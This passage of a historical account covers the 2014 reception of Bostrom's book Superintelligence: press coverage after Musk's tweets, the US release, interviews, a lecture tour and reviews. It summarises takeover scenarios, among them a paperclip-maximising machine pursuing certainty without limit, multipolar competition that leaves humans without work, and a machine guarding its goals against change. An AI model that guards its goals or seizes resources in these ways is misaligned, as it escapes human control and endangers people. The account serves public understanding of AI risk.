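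### What AI researchers and Bostrom's colleagues said

Reporters who wanted a second opinion mostly reused quotations that predated Musk's tweets. Business Insider quoted Bruno Olshausen, a Berkeley professor who advised Vicarious, as saying that nobody needed to worry about AI going out of control "absent a major paradigm shift". He had said this for an earlier profile of the company. The Verge and RT both quoted a remark made earlier in the year by Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google who expected people to merge with their machines.

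The nearest thing to a response from Bostrom's circle was a short notice on 5 August from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge on whose board he sat. *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported the tweet without commenting on its wording, and noted that the press had named CSER and FHI as two of the few places studying such risks. The mention was useful publicity for both small institutes, regardless of the headlines.

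Emerj judged that Musk's recommendation caused little stir at first among people working on AI, and that attention grew after he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October that "we are summoning the demon". Reporters then asked researchers for their views. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the concern was valid but remote. According to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist, and on 19 November he invited Musk to dinner with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers.

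On 15 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, announced that Musk was donating $10 million for research on AI safety. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of it was to go towards a research centre led by Bostrom.

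## The run-up to the US edition in September 2014

American readers saw headlines about *Superintelligence* for a month before the hardback reached US shops, and some had already read the book by then. Bostrom spent the rest of August giving interviews and preparing to tour the United States.

### The release date and the Amazon page

The US edition probably came out on Wednesday 3 September, the date given on Amazon's US page for the hardback and in a bookseller's catalogue record. Bostrom also began his American tour that day. In early August, Newcomb had told ABC News readers that the book would come out in the US on 1 September, which was Labor Day, a public holiday. Newcomb probably had a provisional date.

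An archived Amazon page from 11 September, eight days after the US release, shows the book on sale for $21.60, a 28% discount on the list price of $29.95. It ranked 1,284th among all books on the site and had 44 customer reviews, averaging 4.4 stars out of five. That is a high rank for a university-press hardback with 44 pages of endnotes, but Amazon's ranks change constantly, and one day's position is a poor guide to total sales. Amazon also suggested buying it together with Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Musk had recommended both books, but people interested in the subject might have bought the pair anyway.

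Three scientists endorse the book on the page. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, writes that Bostrom "charts the submerged rocks of the future with unprecedented detail". Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, thinks the book may change the minds of people who dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asks how people can ensure that the biggest event in human history doesn't become the last. His question closely follows the wording of the letter that he, Russell and Hawking had published in May.

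Bostrom had connections to all three endorsers. He thanks Russell and Tegmark in his acknowledgements, and he sat on the board of the Cambridge centre that Rees had co-founded. Publishers often get endorsements from an author's allies, so these are weak evidence of what an unconnected scientist would have thought. Russell's endorsement was still worth having, because many AI researchers, the people Bostrom most needed to persuade, had learned the subject from Russell's textbook.

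The page also quotes two of the British reviews, Cookson's and Clegg's. The extract from Clegg's review recommends the book to anyone trying to build an AI and to "physicists who think there is no point to philosophy", but leaves out his three-star rating.

The earliest customer review on the page is dated 15 July, seven weeks before the US release, and was written by someone who had received a free copy. The reviewer was not much surprised that, after more than 200 pages, Bostrom had not worked out what to do about superintelligence. The review also describes the coming machine as "self-aware", though Bostrom's argument doesn't require self-awareness.

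On 25 August a customer reviewed a Kindle copy he had bought from Amazon, so the company's American site was selling the electronic edition before the hardback came out. He had wanted a book like this for about fifteen years. He particularly liked the survey of experts, because futurists could now cite its estimates instead of pointing to a graph of processor speeds.

### The *New York Times* ranking

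*The New York Times* ranked *Superintelligence* 17th on its list of best-selling science books for August 2014, published on 8 September, although the hardback did not go on sale in the United States until September. Kindle sales, advance orders or copies imported from Britain might explain the ranking, but there is no public account of which sales the paper counted for that list.

The science list was separate from the paper's main bestseller lists. In a statement of 11 September about a redesign of its book pages, The New York Times put Science among its "niche lists", along with Humor, Travel and Animals. Four of these lists would appear in print each week, in rotation. Quartz's *The New York Times Book Review is adding new categories* explains that the editors were taking the science list from another section of the paper. A book could therefore reach 17th place by outselling most other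 science books, while selling far too few copies for the main nonfiction list. However, the paper said it dropped the monthly science list in 2019 because the same titles often appeared on the nonfiction lists, according to infoDOCKET's *The New York Times Updates and Expands Its Best Sellers Lists* (2019).

Later descriptions of the book rarely distinguished the science list from the main list. Khatchadourian called it "a Times best-seller" in 2015, and the publisher's description in the bookseller's record begins with "A New York Times bestseller". The science list is enough to justify the phrase, but most readers would take it to mean the main list. The August ranking also can't be used to work out how many copies sold because of Musk's tweets without at least a comparison with July.

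### The August interviews

Bostrom gave interviews to two large American news sites in the second half of August. The first appeared on Vox by 19 August. In *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, Matthews (2014) explained that superintelligent machines might cure diseases and free people from work, which most reports on Musk's tweets had left out. The headline was much cruder than the article, since Bostrom thought disaster was avoidable.

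Three days later *The Huffington Post* published a longer interview by Kathleen Miles, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. Noema, a magazine she later co-founded, now hosts it without its original date. Miles asked whether the makers of the paperclip machine could limit it to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom answered that the machine would then try to maximise the probability of having made exactly that number. It might recount the thousand paperclips forever, or build a counting device the size of a planet. He gives the same reply in the book for a target of a million paperclips, and it again assumes that the machine would not stop at any level of certainty short of complete.

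Miles also asked about a part of the book that the August news reports had mostly ignored. The paperclip story has a single superintelligence with no rivals. In what Bostrom calls a "multipolar" scenario, progress is slower and many systems reach a similar level at about the same time. People might then face ruin through ordinary economic competition:

1. A digital mind takes about a minute to copy, while a new human worker takes a couple of decades to raise.
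2. The number of digital workers grows until competition drives their income down to the cost of keeping one running.
3. That cost is probably lower than the cost of keeping a person alive, so people can no longer support themselves by working.

Bostrom thought people would most likely die out in this case, unless society held together well enough for some of them to live on investment returns.

The interview includes a passage from the book that compares people with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, because cars and tractors had taken over their work. This decline did not require any hostility towards horses. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them. Bostrom's exception depends on that difference, and on whether anyone would still respect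 people's property once their labour was worthless.

Bostrom told Miles that a sane and well-organised humanity would postpone building a superintelligence until it knew how to do so safely. It would then wait "another generation or two" before going ahead, in case it had missed a flaw. "Unfortunately, we do not have the ability to pause," he added. He thought steady improvements to software and chips were too profitable for anyone to stop.

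Bostrom suggested making people cleverer, most plausibly by choosing among embryos during fertility treatment, so that a later generation could solve the control problem. This would take decades, since a child born in 2025 would not turn twenty-five until 2050. The median expert in his own survey gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040. Bostrom acknowledged that he was assuming superintelligence would not arrive before the second half of the century.

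More immediately, Bostrom hoped the book would attract more researchers to the control problem. He estimated that "maybe six people" were working on it full time.

### The American tour

Bostrom gave seven talks in ten days, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's schedule.

| Date | Place | Host or venue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Washington, DC | Noblis, a non-profit that advises government agencies |
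| 4 September | Harvard University | Future of Life Institute and Harvard Effective Altruism |
| 8 September | Chicago | Chicago Council on Science and Technology |
| 9 September | Seattle | Microsoft Research |
| 9 September | Seattle | Town Hall Seattle |
| 11 September | Mountain View, California | Google |
| 12 September | Berkeley, California | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

Bostrom visited Microsoft and Google, which were investing heavily in AI. His evening event at Town Hall Seattle sold out. In Chicago, the Council on Science and Technology charged most visitors $12 and offered signed copies of the book for $20, less than Amazon's price.

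The Harvard audience probably included people who already knew Bostrom's work. *Meetup : Nick Bostrom Talk on Superintelligence (2014)*, a notice on LessWrong, invited the site's Boston readers. Harvard Effective Altruism, part of a movement of people who try to work out how they can do the most good, hosted the talk with the Future of Life Institute, which was only a few months old. The organisers left time for questions afterwards.

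The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, hosted the Berkeley talk. MIRI's *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014) announced the event on 25 July, more than a week before Musk's tweets, so at least that part of the tour would have happened without him. The room held 150 people, and Russell was to introduce Bostrom. The talk later reached a much larger audience because the American public-affairs broadcaster C-SPAN recorded it for its BookTV programme. In November MIRI told its readers that the video and a transcript were available.

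### The American articles

On 11 September, *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for American academics, published *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014). The article opened by replacing the "evil robot overlord" with a machine whose only goal is more paperclips, which was a clear improvement on the robot stories of August.

Chen also reported Bostrom as saying that the danger comes from a powerful agent that "lacks common sense". The phrase could mislead, because more common sense would not make a machine care what its makers meant.

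*Slate* published an extract from the book under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The passage, which explains how intelligence relates to goals, gave American readers some of Bostrom's own reasoning instead of a reporter's summary. The headline didn't match Bostrom's approach, since he mostly avoids telling readers how to feel.

Ronald Bailey reviewed the book on 12 September for *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. His review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, starts with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which people have overthrown their thinking machines and made it a capital crime to build another. Bailey thought Bostrom was probably right that nobody could overthrow a real superintelligence. He agreed that preparing for one was "the essential task of our age".

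One of Bailey's two reservations was that Bostrom had been too quick to dismiss joining human brains to computers. Bostrom argues that implants are medically risky and that the brain's limited processing power would limit the combination. Bailey replied that tiny machines might one day connect a brain safely to enormous computing power. The computers would do most of the thinking, while the brain supplied the values and goals.

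If this worked, it would also solve the control problem, because a person would be choosing the goals. But a brain that does only a small part of the thinking can't check most of what the computers do. The computers would have to interpret the person's wishes correctly, so programmers would still face the difficulty of getting a machine to do what people want.

Bailey's other doubt was about politics. Bostrom wants researchers and their backers to commit to developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and he favours an international project so that nobody feels pressed to rush. Bailey called this "a nice sentiment" but thought commercial and national rivalries made it unlikely. Bostrom was hardly more hopeful himself. He told Miles that people were very poor at dealing with big global problems.

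Bailey also wrote that about 10 per cent of AI researchers expected human-level machines within ten years. Readers argued about this figure in a LessWrong thread with the same title as the review. One thought Bailey had misread the survey, in which half the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2022. The two claims differ because ten researchers could each give a 10 per cent chance without any of them expecting the machines to arrive. Another reader checked a graph in the survey paper and thought Bailey's figure might be right after all. A third marvelled at how much attention a single book by a prominent academic could bring to the subject.

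MetaFilter's round-up, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, collected several of these articles on 16 September. Within an hour its readers had posted dozens of comments, many of them jokes. Several readers doubted that a machine could go on improving itself. One argued that a program trying to raise its own intelligence would probably get stuck at a point where every small change made it worse. In Bostrom's formula, this means the difficulty of further improvement would rise faster than the machine's ability to improve itself. Another reader answered that a machine as clever as its designers would matter a great deal even if it became only a thousand times faster and then stopped.

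Another commenter asked why a machine slightly cleverer than people wouldn't share Bostrom's worries and refuse to build a stronger one. This is a good question, because Bostrom expects a machine to protect its goals, and a badly designed successor might abandon them. But the machine may have an easier task than people do. If its goal is written in its code, it can copy the goal exactly, while people would first have to work out how to write down their values. The objection is stronger for a machine whose goals are not stored in a form it can read.

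Coverage continued through the autumn. In a later appeal to supporters, the Future of Humanity Institute called the book the highlight of its year and counted more than 1,000 media pieces about its research in 2014. That count covers all of the institute's work that year, including more than twenty publications and policy reports, so only an unknown fraction of the pieces were about *Superintelligence*.
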